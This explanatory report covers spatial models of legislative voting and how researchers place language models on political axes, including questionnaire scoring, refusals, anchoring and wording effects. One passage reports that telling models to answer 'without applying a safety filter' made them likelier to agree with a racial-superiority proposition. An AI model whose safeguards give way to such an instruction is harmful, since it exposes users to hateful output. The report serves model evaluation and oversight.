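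The positions of the legislators and the policies are both unknown at the start. The program therefore fixes the legislators' positions while it estimates the policies' positions, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the estimates almost stop changing.

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, use squared distance instead. A legislator at x gets −‖x − y‖² from a yes outcome at y and −‖x − z‖² from a no outcome at z, each with a random amount added. When we subtract one from the other, the x² terms cancel, which leaves

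Pr(yes) = Φ(b′x − a), with b = 2(y − z)/σ and a = (y′y − z′z)/σ.

Here Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve, and σ is the size of the random part. Educational testers use the same formula, which they call an *item response model*. For them, x is a pupil's ability, a is related to the question's difficulty, and b is how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones. If the yes outcome is at 1, the no outcome is at 0 and σ is 1, a legislator at 0.5 has a 50% chance of voting yes and a legislator at 1 has an 84% chance. We can learn almost nothing about legislators' positions on the axis from a vote with b near zero.

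The choice between the two formulas matters little when one axis fits well. Clinton and colleagues applied both to the 1999–2000 House of Representatives, and the two sets of positions correlated at 0.996.

### What the votes can't settle

McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *X-Politics*, compare scaling to drawing a map from a table of driving distances. The distances between eleven American cities are enough to work out the cities' relative positions. But they don't determine which way is north, so the map is just as accurate if we turn it round.

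The same is true of votes. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the legislators and policies together doesn't change the distances between them, so it doesn't change the predicted votes. The unit of length is also arbitrary, because a map drawn at twice the size predicts the same votes if the analyst adjusts the other parameters to match.

Analysts therefore have to fix these things by assumption. On one axis, they can put the Democrat Edward Kennedy at −1 and the Republican Jesse Helms at +1. They can instead set the average position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, but they must still choose which end to call left. In the NOMINATE software, the user does this by naming a legislator who must get a positive score. With d axes, the analyst needs d(d + 1) such assumptions, or six for two axes. Potthoff (2018) objects that with two or more axes, the usual assumptions are arbitrary but affect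 the results.

A score of zero has no political meaning of its own. If the average is set to zero, a centrist's score moves to the right whenever a group of left-wing members joins the legislature.

Changes over time are hard to measure for the same reason. Clinton and colleagues compared senators' votes before and after May 2001, when James Jeffords left the Republicans and gave the Democrats control of the Senate. If every senator had moved right by the same amount, the votes would have looked the same as if the proposals had moved left, so the researchers could measure only how senators moved relative to one another. An evaluator who changes the questionnaire between two versions of a language model has the same problem, unless some questions stay the same.

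### How good is 90 per cent?

*Why the Political World is Flat* (McMurray, 2019) cites Poole and Rosenthal's finding that one dimension predicts almost 90% of votes in the House and Senate. McCarty and colleagues report a figure of about 93% for the Congress that began in 2007.

These percentages need a baseline, because many votes are easy to predict. The Senate passed the Open Housing Act of 1968 by 71 votes to 20. A map with two axes gets three of these votes wrong, so it is 97% accurate, but guessing that every senator voted yes would be 78% accurate. The map avoids 17 of the 20 errors in that guess, and this 85% reduction is more informative than the 97% accuracy.

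Over many votes, the share of errors removed is

(accuracy − average winning share) / (1 − average winning share).

If winning sides average 65% of the vote, 85% accuracy removes 20/35 of the errors, or 57%. The same accuracy is much less impressive when votes are lopsided:

| Accuracy | Errors removed if winners average 65% | Errors removed if winners average 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 57% | 25% |
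| 90% | 71% | 50% |
| 93% | 80% | 65% |

Accuracy also depends on which votes are included. For the House of 1999–2000, NOMINATE discarded the most lopsided votes and used 871. Clinton and colleagues kept every vote that wasn't unanimous, 1,073 in all, and report an accuracy of 89.9%. Almost any method predicts nearly unanimous votes well, so including them raises accuracy without showing that the axis is any better.

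Raw accuracy can also make a second axis look unimportant. According to Poole and colleagues, one axis correctly predicted 80.5% of votes in the Senate of 1967–68, and two predicted 84.3%. Because winning sides averaged about 70% of the vote, guessing that every senator voted with the winning side would have been wrong about 30% of the time. One axis removed 35% of those errors, and two removed 48%.

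McCarty and colleagues find that issues related to race made a second axis necessary in two periods, roughly 1829–1851 and 1937–1970, one of which includes that Senate. A southern Democrat in the 1960s could support most of the party's economic programme and still oppose voting rights for African Americans. In 1815–1824 and 1851–1853, even ten axes fitted the votes poorly.

A second axis doesn't have to be about policy. Rosenthal and Voeten's *Government Instability with Perfect Spatial Voting* finds two axes in the French Fourth Republic (1946–1958), one for economic left and right and another that has more to do with strategy. The second axis accounts for parties with opposed economic views voting together against the government.

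Party membership is a stricter baseline for a modern Congress. Suppose a chamber has 60 members of one party and 40 of another, the parties take opposite sides on every vote, and 90% of each party's members follow the party line. The winning side then gets 58 votes. Guessing that everyone votes with the winners produces 42 errors per vote, while guessing from party labels produces 10. The labels remove 76% of the errors, although they don't distinguish between members of the same party.

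### Party conflict can flatten the map

Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, argue that conflict between parties can make many-sided preferences look one-dimensional. Suppose legislators have positions on 15 unrelated issues, each with a variance of 1. The first principal component accounts for a fifteenth of the total variance, or 7%. Splitting the legislators into two equal parties and moving the parties' averages 4 units apart on four of the issues raises that share to 17/31, or 55%, because the gap between the parties adds 16 to the variance in a single direction. The 15 issues remain unrelated within each party.

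To test how a gap between the parties affects scaling, they ran 3,600 simulations of a 101-member legislature, varying the size of the gap and the number of issue dimensions. Without a gap, one axis fitted the simulated votes as well as it fits real Senate votes only when there were very few dimensions. With a gap of about 3 units, the fit was generally similar to the Senate's whether there was one dimension or fifteen, though it was sometimes noticeably worse when the parties differed on only one dimension. A gap of 3 or 4 units is realistic, since it resembles the gap in the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War.

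In the simulations, scaling each party separately gave a better idea of the true number of dimensions. Aldrich and colleagues then scaled votes from the real Senate from 1945 to 2010. The votes looked more and more one-dimensional over time when they scaled all senators together, but this trend disappeared when they scaled each party separately. They conclude that the parties have moved apart, but that the number of dimensions may not have fallen.

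This doesn't prove that the Senate has many dimensions. Scaling one party alone leaves out the votes on which its members all agree. The simulations also assume that votes dividing a party come up at random, but party leaders may keep them off the agenda. Nor does party loyalty fully explain how legislators vote, because their positions are quite consistent over time, even relative to others in their own party.

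Other studies find more structure than a single axis shows. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* reports that most major bills and policy areas are multidimensional when analysed separately, even in Congresses that look one-dimensional as a whole. Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, discuss positions estimated from votes, donations, campaign platforms and social media. These measures agree closely about who is to the left of whom across the two parties, but only weakly within each party.

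Scaling also doesn't reveal what an axis means. It finds the axis that best predicts the votes, and a researcher names it afterwards. In *Measurement That Matches Theory*, Morucci, Foster and colleagues (2021) instead decide first which votes should depend on which theoretical concept, and then estimate a position for each concept. In two Congresses half a century apart, their two axes were usually strongly correlated, which they interpret as a sign of partisan voting. An analyst who had required the axes to be uncorrelated might have found one that mixed the two concepts and another with no clear meaning.

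The main risk for oversight is reading too much into differences within a party. The axis may predict a senator's votes well because it identifies the senator's party, yet be a poor measure of whether that senator is more hawkish than a colleague in the same party.

### When the two ends vote together

In the item response model, the probability of a yes vote steadily rises from left to right if b is positive and falls if b is negative. Legislators at the two ends should therefore rarely vote together against the middle, but they sometimes do, for opposite reasons. In February 2019, the House voted on a bill to end a partial government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it didn't fund a border wall, while some left-wing Democrats opposed it because it didn't cut funding for border detention enough.

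*Ends Against the Middle*, by Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, shows how such votes can distort the scores. NOMINATE placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America, to the right of about 86% of House Democrats. She had often voted with Republicans against her own party, so the method placed her close to them.

An *unfolding model* fixes this by allowing for two unrecorded reasons behind a no vote, that the legislator finds the bill too far left or too far right. The probability of a yes vote can then peak near the bill's position and fall on both sides. A legislator's other votes indicate which reason is more likely. In this model, Ocasio-Cortez and her allies in the group known as the Squad are by far the most left-wing members of the House.

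The same problem is common in the US Supreme Court. In a 2014 case about how much a man convicted of possessing child pornography should pay a victim, the majority held that he should pay only for the losses he had caused. Justice Sotomayor dissented because she thought he should pay for all of the victim's losses. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Scalia and Thomas, dissented because he thought the man should pay nothing. The voting record puts all four on the same side. In about a quarter of the cases that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery studied, the most left-wing and most right-wing justices voted together.

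In December 2025, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, proposed a different correction. They add a term to the formula for each legislator on each vote:

Pr(yes) = Φ(bx − a + γ).

The term γ can account for a vote that doesn't fit the legislator's position, so that the vote no longer affects the estimate. Each nonzero γ adds a fixed penalty, so the method uses γ only for votes that fit very badly. In one simulation, the researchers reversed 80 votes for each of four left-wing legislators. The standard method placed these legislators more than 0.6 units too far to the right, while the new method placed them within 0.2 units of their true positions.

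The corrections are large for some members of the real House of 2019–2020. In this table, 0 is the most left-wing position in the House and 1 is the most right-wing.

| Representative | Standard method | Corrected for protest votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | 0.475 | 0.032 |
| Rashida Tlaib (Democrat) | 0.439 | 0.045 |
| Ilhan Omar (Democrat) | 0.430 | 0.020 |
| Matt Gaetz (Republican) | 0.696 | 0.926 |
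| Thomas Massie (Republican) | 0.755 | 0.989 |

The value 0.475 is close to the right-hand end of the Democratic party, because the scale includes Republicans and Democrats held about 54% of the seats. Seo and colleagues instead describe it as near the middle of the Democratic group. The position near the right-hand end agrees with the 86th percentile in the earlier study.

The corrected positions match these politicians' public statements far better. But a method that sets aside the votes that fit the axis worst can't provide evidence that one axis is enough. Those votes also still count in the legislature. In May 2021, the House passed a security funding bill by 213 to 212 after three members of the Squad voted against it and three others voted "present".

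A yes-or-no questionnaire for a language model has the same weakness. If a model answers no to a moderate climate tax, the evaluator can't tell whether its output favours a higher tax or none without asking about those options too.

### Citizens fit the line less well

Philip Converse used the word *constraint* for how well one of a person's political positions predicts the others. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he compared candidates for Congress with a sample of the public. The average association between positions on pairs of domestic issues was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

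A survey that asks each question once can't show whether a person's unusual combination of answers is stable or would change if they were asked again. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) uses repeated answers from the same people to separate stable views from unstable answers. It finds that, on average across prominent US issues, one ideological dimension accounts for about a seventh of the variation in opinion, stable views that don't follow this dimension for three sevenths, and unstable answers for the remaining three sevenths. The dimension therefore explains only about a quarter of the stable variation. Adding a second dimension doubles ideology's share. One dimension also explains almost twice as much for people who know a lot about politics as for those who know little.

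A seventh seems hard to reconcile with Boris Shor's 2014 finding, also cited by McMurray, that a single dimension explains 80% of voters' opinions. The two figures may differ partly because they measure different things. If the 80% is a share of answers predicted correctly, like the congressional figures, it has to be compared with a baseline. In the earlier example of a population with two camps, an axis that explained a seventh of the variance would predict 69% of answers, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It would predict more if most people gave the same answer to many of the questions.

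Weak constraint also makes "moderate" ambiguous. Broockman argues in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016) that a citizen's ideological score mostly measures how consistently they take one side, rather than how moderate their views are. Someone who wants to abolish private health insurance and deport every unauthorised immigrant can therefore score as a "moderate", like the language model whose left-wing and right-wing stances cancelled out.

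In *Moderates* (2023), Fowler, Hill and colleagues reply that many people in the middle really are centrists, and that these centrists make up a large proportion of the American public. They base this on a statistical model that allows for three kinds of respondent: people whose answers follow from a position on the left–right line, people whose views the line summarises poorly, and people who aren't paying attention.

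The item response model helps explain how answers can tell these groups apart. Suppose a survey asks about background checks for gun buyers, a ban on all handguns, more border guards, and mass deportation. A centrist might support the checks and the guards but reject the other two proposals. A person with strong liberal views on guns and strong conservative views on immigration might support all four. Both people's answers average out to the middle, but only the centrist's answers fit a position in the middle of the line. The survey must include proposals like the handgun ban to tell the two people apart, because both support the milder ones.

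The results of Fowler and colleagues are compatible with those of Lauderdale and colleagues, because a line can describe a person better than the two alternatives do and still leave most of that person's answers unexplained. An evaluator who wants to compare a language model with "the moderate voter" therefore needs to check that voter's views on each issue.

### Why one axis may emerge anyway

McMurray offers an explanation, which doesn't rely on party discipline, for why politicians' positions fit so well on one axis when citizens' views are so loosely connected. In this model, all voters want whatever is best for society, but they have different information about what that is. Some issues are logically linked, so a voter's opinion on one affects their opinion on another. For example, a voter who thinks government spending can end a recession has some reason to think lower interest rates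 can too, because both beliefs fit the same theory of how the economy works.

Two candidates then choose policies on both issues. If the issues were unrelated, the candidates could move apart in any direction, and the model wouldn't predict which positions go together. If the issues are linked at all, either one candidate supports both kinds of stimulus and the other supports neither, or each candidate supports a different kind. The second arrangement is unstable, so the model predicts the first.

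Any correlation above zero, however weak, makes candidates behave as they would if it were perfect, while voters' own opinions remain only loosely connected. This fits Converse's finding that candidates are more consistent than the public. It could also explain why similar bundles of positions appear in different countries. McMurray cites a study of eighty parties in seventeen countries over twenty-five years, in which one dimension correctly categorised nearly 90% of policy positions.

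The history of Congress is harder to explain by logical links between issues. Aldrich and colleagues point out that civil rights and abortion once lay off the main axis and joined it only after the parties had divided over them. If logic alone tied these issues to economic policy, it should have done so earlier. Some positions may go together because of logic and others because of party strategy.

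In either case, politicians' consistency doesn't show that the issues themselves are closely connected. If McMurray is right, two issues may be almost unrelated in voters' minds and still go together in every candidate's platform.

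## How do researchers place language models on a political axis?

Researchers place a language model on a political axis by asking it a set of questions and applying a rule that turns its answers into a position. The source of the rule varies by method, and so does the meaning of a score of zero. Questionnaires such as the Political Compass come with a rule set in advance. Item response models, which political scientists also use for legislators, estimate the rule from the answers. In a newer approach, researchers derive the rule from the votes of real parties and then apply it to language models.

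### Questionnaires with fixed weights

The Political Compass is an online questionnaire from 2001. It has 62 propositions, one of which is that business people and manufacturers are more important than writers and artists. Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each answer is worth a certain number of points on either an economic axis, from left to right, or a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. The website adds up the points and gives respondents a score between −10 and +10 on each axis.

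Evaluators put the same propositions to language models. The website Tracking AI, run by Maxim Lott, does this every day. If a chatbot refuses to answer, the site asks again, up to ten times. If it still gets no answer, it records a refusal and scores the chatbot's most recent answer, so a chatbot that stops answering political questions keeps its old position.

The exact scoring rule is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 sets of random answers to the website and looked for the weights that would produce the scores it returned. They found that 18 propositions affect only the economic axis, 43 affect only the social axis, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47, so one economic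 answer counts more than twice as much as one social answer. Across all the propositions, these changes add up to about 20 points on each axis, the full width of the scale.

Because the scoring weights are fixed, a model's score doesn't depend on which other models the evaluator tests, and the same answers would have earned the same score twenty years ago. But nobody's answers can show that the axes are wrong or that a question belongs on a different axis. Debevc and colleagues also point out that there is no reason to expect (0,0) to match average opinion in any country today.

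Recent models still score well away from that point. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave the official questionnaire to five models, including GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French. All fifteen positions were on the economic left, and fourteen were on the libertarian side. In English, Mistral Large scored −4.87 on the economic axis and −5.35 on the social axis.

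A score near zero is harder to interpret. Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and varied the order and labels of the answer options. With this design, a model that chooses at random, or always picks the first option, ends up at (0,0) on average. They therefore also looked at the individual answers. This table shows some of their results for the economic propositions.

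| Model | Answers that were "strongly" agree or disagree | Answers on the left-wing side |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 79% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to be a centrist | 21% | 64% |

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, is near the centre because its answers, most of them strong, point left and right equally often, as we would expect if the content of the propositions had no effect on them. Telling Gemma 3 27B to be a centrist moves it closer to the centre mainly by making its answers milder, and nearly two thirds of them are still on the left. An evaluator who saw only the coordinates could mistake either result for political balance.

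A model can ignore the content of the propositions and still score away from the centre. If it strongly disagrees with everything, it scores about zero on the economic axis, where agreement counts as left-wing for nine propositions and right-wing for the other nine. On the social axis the split is 31 to 12, so the same model scores about 4.4 points from the centre.

### Item response models and refusals

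An item response model can estimate how sharply a question separates left from right only if the respondents answer it differently. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) created these differences by training two versions each of Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-3.5, one to give liberal answers and the other to give conservative ones. These versions serve as *anchors*, respondents whose known leanings fix the direction of the axis. The researchers then compared the ordinary models with the anchors on 105 test items.

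The models could also decline to answer. Suppose a model declines 80 of the 105 items, takes the left-wing side on 20 and the right-wing side on 5. With −1 for left and +1 for right, its average is −0.14 if refusals count as zero, and −0.60 if the evaluator leaves them out. The first average makes the model look nearly neutral, and the second doesn't show that it rarely answers.

Wachter and colleagues address this by first estimating each model's tendency to avoid answering, then estimating its political lean from the answers it gives. In the example, the evaluator would report that the model declines about three quarters of the items and leans left on the rest. The second estimate can also account for which items the model answered. If even the conservative anchor gives left-wing answers to those items, the model's twenty left-wing answers are weak evidence of its own lean.

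They found that the ordinary models often avoided political items, and argue that this calls earlier claims of partisan bias into question. This is a fair objection to tests that force a choice. But a model that declines most political questions can still lean one way in the answers it does give, and users will see those.

The second stage also can't recover the answers a model didn't give. This matters if a model is more likely to refuse when its answer would fall on one side. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, found that Llama 3.1 8B often refused when told to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social topics, whereas Gemma 2 9B usually complied. A lean estimated only from Llama's remaining answers would understate the instruction's effect.

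### The anchoring problem

Scores from an anchored model are relative to the anchors. Suppose that, on a scale that describes real politics well, the liberal version of a model sits at −8 but the conservative version was only trained as far as +2. An ordinary model at −3, halfway between them, would score zero, and a balanced model would appear to lean right. An evaluator therefore has to know where the anchors stand among real parties or voters before reading zero as neutral.

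Two axes require more anchors than one. Kabir tested this on votes by American legislators, for whom established scores exist. With no fixed positions, the method found the main left–right axis but usually failed to find a stable second one. Fixing a liberal at −2 and a conservative at +2 made the first axis reliable, but the second could still vary between runs. Both axes became stable only when Kabir fixed a third legislator at 0 on the first axis and 2 on the second. *Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT*, a summary of the same work, reports a correlation of 0.98 with the established scores on the first axis.

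This is good evidence that the method works for legislators, but language models have no established scores to compare with. It is also unclear which respondent should be the third anchor, because it must be neutral on the first axis and known to be extreme on the second.

Kabir also used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, to check whether one axis was enough for the language models. The first factor explained 58% of the variance in Gemma's answers to 126 statements. However, these answers came from one model under nine conditions, and in six of them the prompt told it to be a liberal or a conservative. Those instructions would produce a strong left–right factor by themselves. The result therefore doesn't show that one axis describes how different models vary without such instructions.

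### Projecting models from parliamentary votes

Chen and colleagues take their axes from experts' ratings of real parties and use parliamentary votes to learn how to place a model on those axes. Besides the 2,701 Dutch motions and 15 parties described earlier, their data cover 10,584 Norwegian motions with votes by 9 parties and 2,480 Spanish motions with votes by 10. The data include every motion from a period, so the researchers don't choose the individual questions. They give the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often contains arguments for it.

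The expert ratings come from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10 on two axes. The economic axis runs from left to right, and the cultural axis runs from green and libertarian parties to traditional and nationalist ones.

Chen and colleagues use *partial least squares* to connect votes with ratings. This method finds a weighted sum of votes that varies with the experts' ratings, whereas principal component analysis uses only the votes.

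For one axis, researchers first calculate a weight for each motion. They multiply each party's vote (1 or −1) by that party's rating minus the average rating, then add up the results. Suppose three parties have ratings of 2, 5 and 8, and vote on three motions as follows.

| Voter | Motion 1 | Motion 2 | Motion 3 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left party | For | Against | For | 2 |
| Centre party | For | For | Against | 5 |
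| Right party | Against | For | For | 8 |
| Model A | For | For | For | 5 |
| Model B | Against | Against | For | 5 |

The weights are −6, 6 and 0. The third motion gets no weight because the left and right parties vote together on it. Choosing the scale that best matches the ratings gives

position = 5 + 1.5(x₂ − x₁),

where x₁ and x₂ are the votes on the first two motions. This reproduces all three ratings exactly. With real data, the method repeats these steps on whatever the first weighted sum leaves unexplained.

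Chen and colleagues learn the weights from the parties alone, then apply the formula to each language model's votes. In the example, this places both models at 5.

Researchers check the formula by leaving out one party at a time, fitting the formula to the others and predicting the missing party's ratings. The predictions account for 81–97% of the variance in the ratings, depending on the country and axis, which is different from placing 81–97% of parties correctly. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, 81% corresponds to a typical error of about 1.1 points, and 97% to about 0.4.

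In the Netherlands, the models score roughly 4–6 on the economic axis. Chen and colleagues place them in the same economic band as progressive and centre-left parties such as D66, Volt and GroenLinks-PvdA. On the cultural axis, those parties score about 1–2, but the models score about 5–6, closer to moderate or mildly traditional parties such as the Christian Democrats (CDA). An overseer who guessed a model's cultural score from the parties nearest it on the economic axis would be wrong by about four points on a ten-point scale.

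In Norway, by contrast, the models are much closer to the progressive parties on both axes. In Spain, they form a diagonal line between the moderate left and the centre. Chen and colleagues describe the models as centre-left and culturally progressive in all three countries, but the Dutch cultural scores don't fit that description well.

### Does a central position mean moderation?

The toy example shows one way the method can mislead. The formula gives Model B the same position as the centre party, even though they disagree on every motion. It also gives that position to Model A, which votes for every motion, and, on average, to a model that votes by coin toss.

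Random votes have a predictable effect. Suppose a model copies a party's vote on a share q of the motions and tosses a coin on the rest. Because the formula is linear, the model's average position is

q × (the party's position) + (1 − q) × (a pure coin-tosser's position).

A coin-tosser will usually be near the average party if the parties split fairly evenly on the motions with the largest weights. Suppose the coin-tosser is at 5 on the cultural axis and one party is at 1.5. A model that agrees with that party on 80% of motions has a q of 0.6 and appears at 2.9. With 70% agreement it appears at 3.6, and with 60% at 4.3. It still agrees with this party more than with any other, even though it appears nearer to moderate parties on the map.

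This resembles the Dutch results. When Chen and colleagues counted matching votes, the models agreed most with left-progressive parties such as the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals, not with the Christian Democrats. A drift towards the middle could also explain the unusual combination of positions. Parties such as D66 and Volt are fairly near the middle on economics but near one end of the cultural axis. If a model resembled them, noise would barely move it on the economic axis but would move it a long way towards the middle on the cultural one. Noise could even produce a line like the Spanish one, if the models shared the same voting pattern but had different amounts of noise.

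Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely changed their votes when the researchers reworded the instructions, and usually gave their chosen answer a probability close to 100%. The Norwegian results also show that the method doesn't place every model in the middle.

A model that votes perfectly consistently can also look like a moderate if its combination of views is unfamiliar and doesn't follow the divisions between parties. The Dutch ratings cover at most fourteen of the fifteen parties, because JA21 has no rating. All the differences among fourteen parties fit in thirteen dimensions, so the formula leaves out everything else about a model's 2,701 votes. The standard scaling method similarly misplaced the left-wing Democrats whose protest votes Seo and colleagues corrected for.

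Testing the formula on a missing party doesn't rule this out. The missing party usually resembles some of the others, because parties form coalitions and divide along familiar lines. A language model has no coalition partners and may respond to the wording of a motion in ways that no party does.

A tendency to answer yes or no regardless of content can distort the results too. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked current models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendum proposals in German. Grok 4.20 voted yes on three and Mistral Large on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The main pattern in each model's votes is a preference for "no", but a left–right axis would still give each a position.

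Evaluators can check for these problems by adding artificial voters to the map, including one that votes at random, one that always votes for and one that always votes against. If a language model is close to any of these, its position needs further evidence. Evaluators can also measure how much of the model's voting record they can reproduce from the parties' voting patterns. If the share is low, the map leaves out most of what distinguishes the model.

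The models in this study are also old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about the systems people use now. Apart from one Norwegian and one Spanish model, the models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and six small open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

### Newer models on maps of politicians and voters

Barmettler applied a similar method to 66 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The map is based on the answers of 184 members of the Swiss parliament to 67 policy questions on Smartvote, a website that helps voters compare candidates. Its axes are the first two principal components of those answers, which explain 66.8% of the variance. Barmettler then projected the models' answers to the same questions onto these axes. Using 184 politicians instead of 15 parties makes the map much more detailed.

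All 66 models are in a small area to the left of the parliament's average. Along the first axis, they differ from one another less than the members of most single parties do. As a group, they are nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party.

Barmettler gave each missing answer a value of 50, halfway between no and yes, which could have pulled the models towards the centre. After excluding the models that refused most often, Barmettler tried other values, and the group was still clearly away from the parliament's average.

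As in the Netherlands, the party nearest a model on the map isn't always the one with the most similar answers. Most flagship models agree more with the Social Democrats and the Greens than with the Centre party. The map uses two dimensions, while the agreement score uses all 67 questions. The score also compares a model with each member of a party separately, so a party whose members disagree with one another scores lower than a more united party whose average position is equally close.

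Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, place models and people on the same map at the same time, instead of fitting the map to people first. A revised version covers 43 models, including GPT-5.4. They told the models to act as members of Congress voting on 1,221 bills, as Supreme Court justices deciding 1,749 cases, and as voters answering 46 survey questions. They estimated positions separately for each of these three groups.

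Compared with legislators, the models spread across nearly the whole gap between the two parties. On the justices' scale, every model is to the left of Chief Justice Roberts. Compared with voters, every model is on the Democratic side, and some are further left than the average strong Democrat.

Choosing a different zero can't explain all of this, because the order of the models changes too. GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative models on the congressional scale but among the most liberal on the voter scale, so even its position relative to other models depends on the scale. Phi 3.5 MoE moves in the opposite direction. The two scales differ in their questions, assigned role and comparison group, and we can't tell from the study which difference matters most.

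Another weakness of the judicial scale is that it partly describes how language models differ from one another. The researchers fixed its direction with Antonin Scalia on the right and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the left, but the data contain 40 models and only 16 justices. For 305 of the cases, no votes by individual justices are recorded, so only the models' answers determine how those cases affect the scale.

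Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, is among the most liberal on both the congressional and judicial scales. Its answers also depended more on the order of the options than any other model's did. Its extreme position may therefore come from the format of the questions, just as a model that always disagrees gets an extreme social score on the Political Compass.

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that models look moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different issues cancel out. Mistral Large, for example, gives liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative ones on policing. To support this argument, they measure inconsistency as the variance of each respondent's answers, with liberal answers scored −1 and conservative ones +1. The variance averages 0.60 for the models, about the same as for strong partisans, compared with 0.79 for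 the median voter.

With this coding, however, the variance always equals 1 − m², where m is the respondent's average answer. A variance of 0.60 means about 82% of the answers are on one side, and 0.79 means about 73%. Anyone whose average is near zero must have a high variance, so the measure can't distinguish a true centrist from someone whose strong views cancel out.

About half of the models' positions on individual issues are more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, but only about 3% are more conservative than the average strong Republican's. So on the voter scale, strongly conservative positions like Mistral Large's on policing are too rare to cancel out most of the liberal ones.

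## Does a model keep its position when the question, language or task changes?

A language model's average position on a questionnaire often changes little when an evaluator rewords the instructions. Its stance on a single issue is less stable, and its questionnaire score is a poor predictor of what it does in other tasks.

Researchers have mostly tested two of the four things an overseer might want from an axis. They have tested reliability, or whether the score would stay the same if the evaluator asked differently, and whether the score predicts stances that the evaluator didn't measure. They have focused much less on whether an axis correctly shows which policies individual voters or majorities prefer.

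### Wording and answer format

Early studies usually forced models to choose one of the four answers to each question on the Political Compass. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the same questions without forcing a choice. Four of the models never picked an answer. In a sample of 100 responses without a pick, 63 argued both sides and only 6 refused outright. Forcing a choice therefore removed the balanced answers that many of these models gave by default.

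Small changes in wording also moved the scores. When the researchers asked Mistral 7B how it "perceives" each proposition instead of asking for its "perspective", its position moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions.

The researchers then asked for free text that took a clear side. On about a third of the propositions, the models had mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text, and they never switched the other way. Röttger and colleagues describe this as a shift towards right-leaning libertarian answers, but a general tendency to disagree would produce a similar pattern. Agreement counts as authoritarian for 72% of the social propositions, so disagreeing more often makes most of these answers more libertarian. On the social axis, 11 of 13 changes for GPT-3.5 and 9 of 13 for Mistral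 were in the libertarian direction. On the economic axis, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10 changes were to the right, which is too few to establish a shift.

Those models date from 2023, and newer ones look steadier. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, with ten wordings of the instructions based on the earlier study. Differences between models accounted for 96.9% of the variance in economic scores on the Political Compass. Even if rewording caused all of the remaining 3.1%, its typical effect would be about 18% as large as a typical difference between models. This is good evidence of reliability, although the wording of the propositions stayed the same.

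Changing the questions is a harder test. Sakhawat and colleagues also compared three questionnaires. The economic axis of the Political Compass correlated at more than 0.9 with the economic axes of the other two. But its libertarian–authoritarian axis correlated at only 0.03 with another questionnaire's measure of authority, compared with either 0.64 or 0.72 (the paper gives both) for cultural progressivism. An evaluator who switched questionnaires would therefore rank the models similarly on economics but could rank them very differently on authority.

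The way a model gives its answer matters too. Debevc and colleagues compared three procedures in English:

- **Direct choice:** the researchers read off the probability that the model gives to each of the four options.
- **Chat:** the model writes a free answer and then picks the option that matches it.
- **Reasoning:** the model works through the question before writing its answer.

The average position was 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian in chat than in direct choice. With reasoning, it was 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than in direct choice. Only twelve prompts per model matched exactly, and the chat differences could be due to chance.

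A larger comparison within the Qwen 3 family found a smaller shift, with reasoning moving economic scores 0.33 points to the left, although some other settings had changed too. Reasoning also made scores vary less from one prompt to another, so an evaluator could mistake this shift in position for a more precise estimate of the same position.

Some instructions have a much larger effect. One version told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this moved social scores by 0.6 to 3.1 points, and the models became noticeably more likely to agree with a proposition about racial superiority. An average over many prompts can therefore depend on which unusual instructions the evaluator includes.

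### Language

Debevc and colleagues also tested the models in 14 languages. Changing the language typically moved a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale, much less than telling a model to play a political role. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −7.4 on the economic axis as a Marxist and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire. The roles generally stayed in the same order in every language. Quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, had a smaller effect than language.

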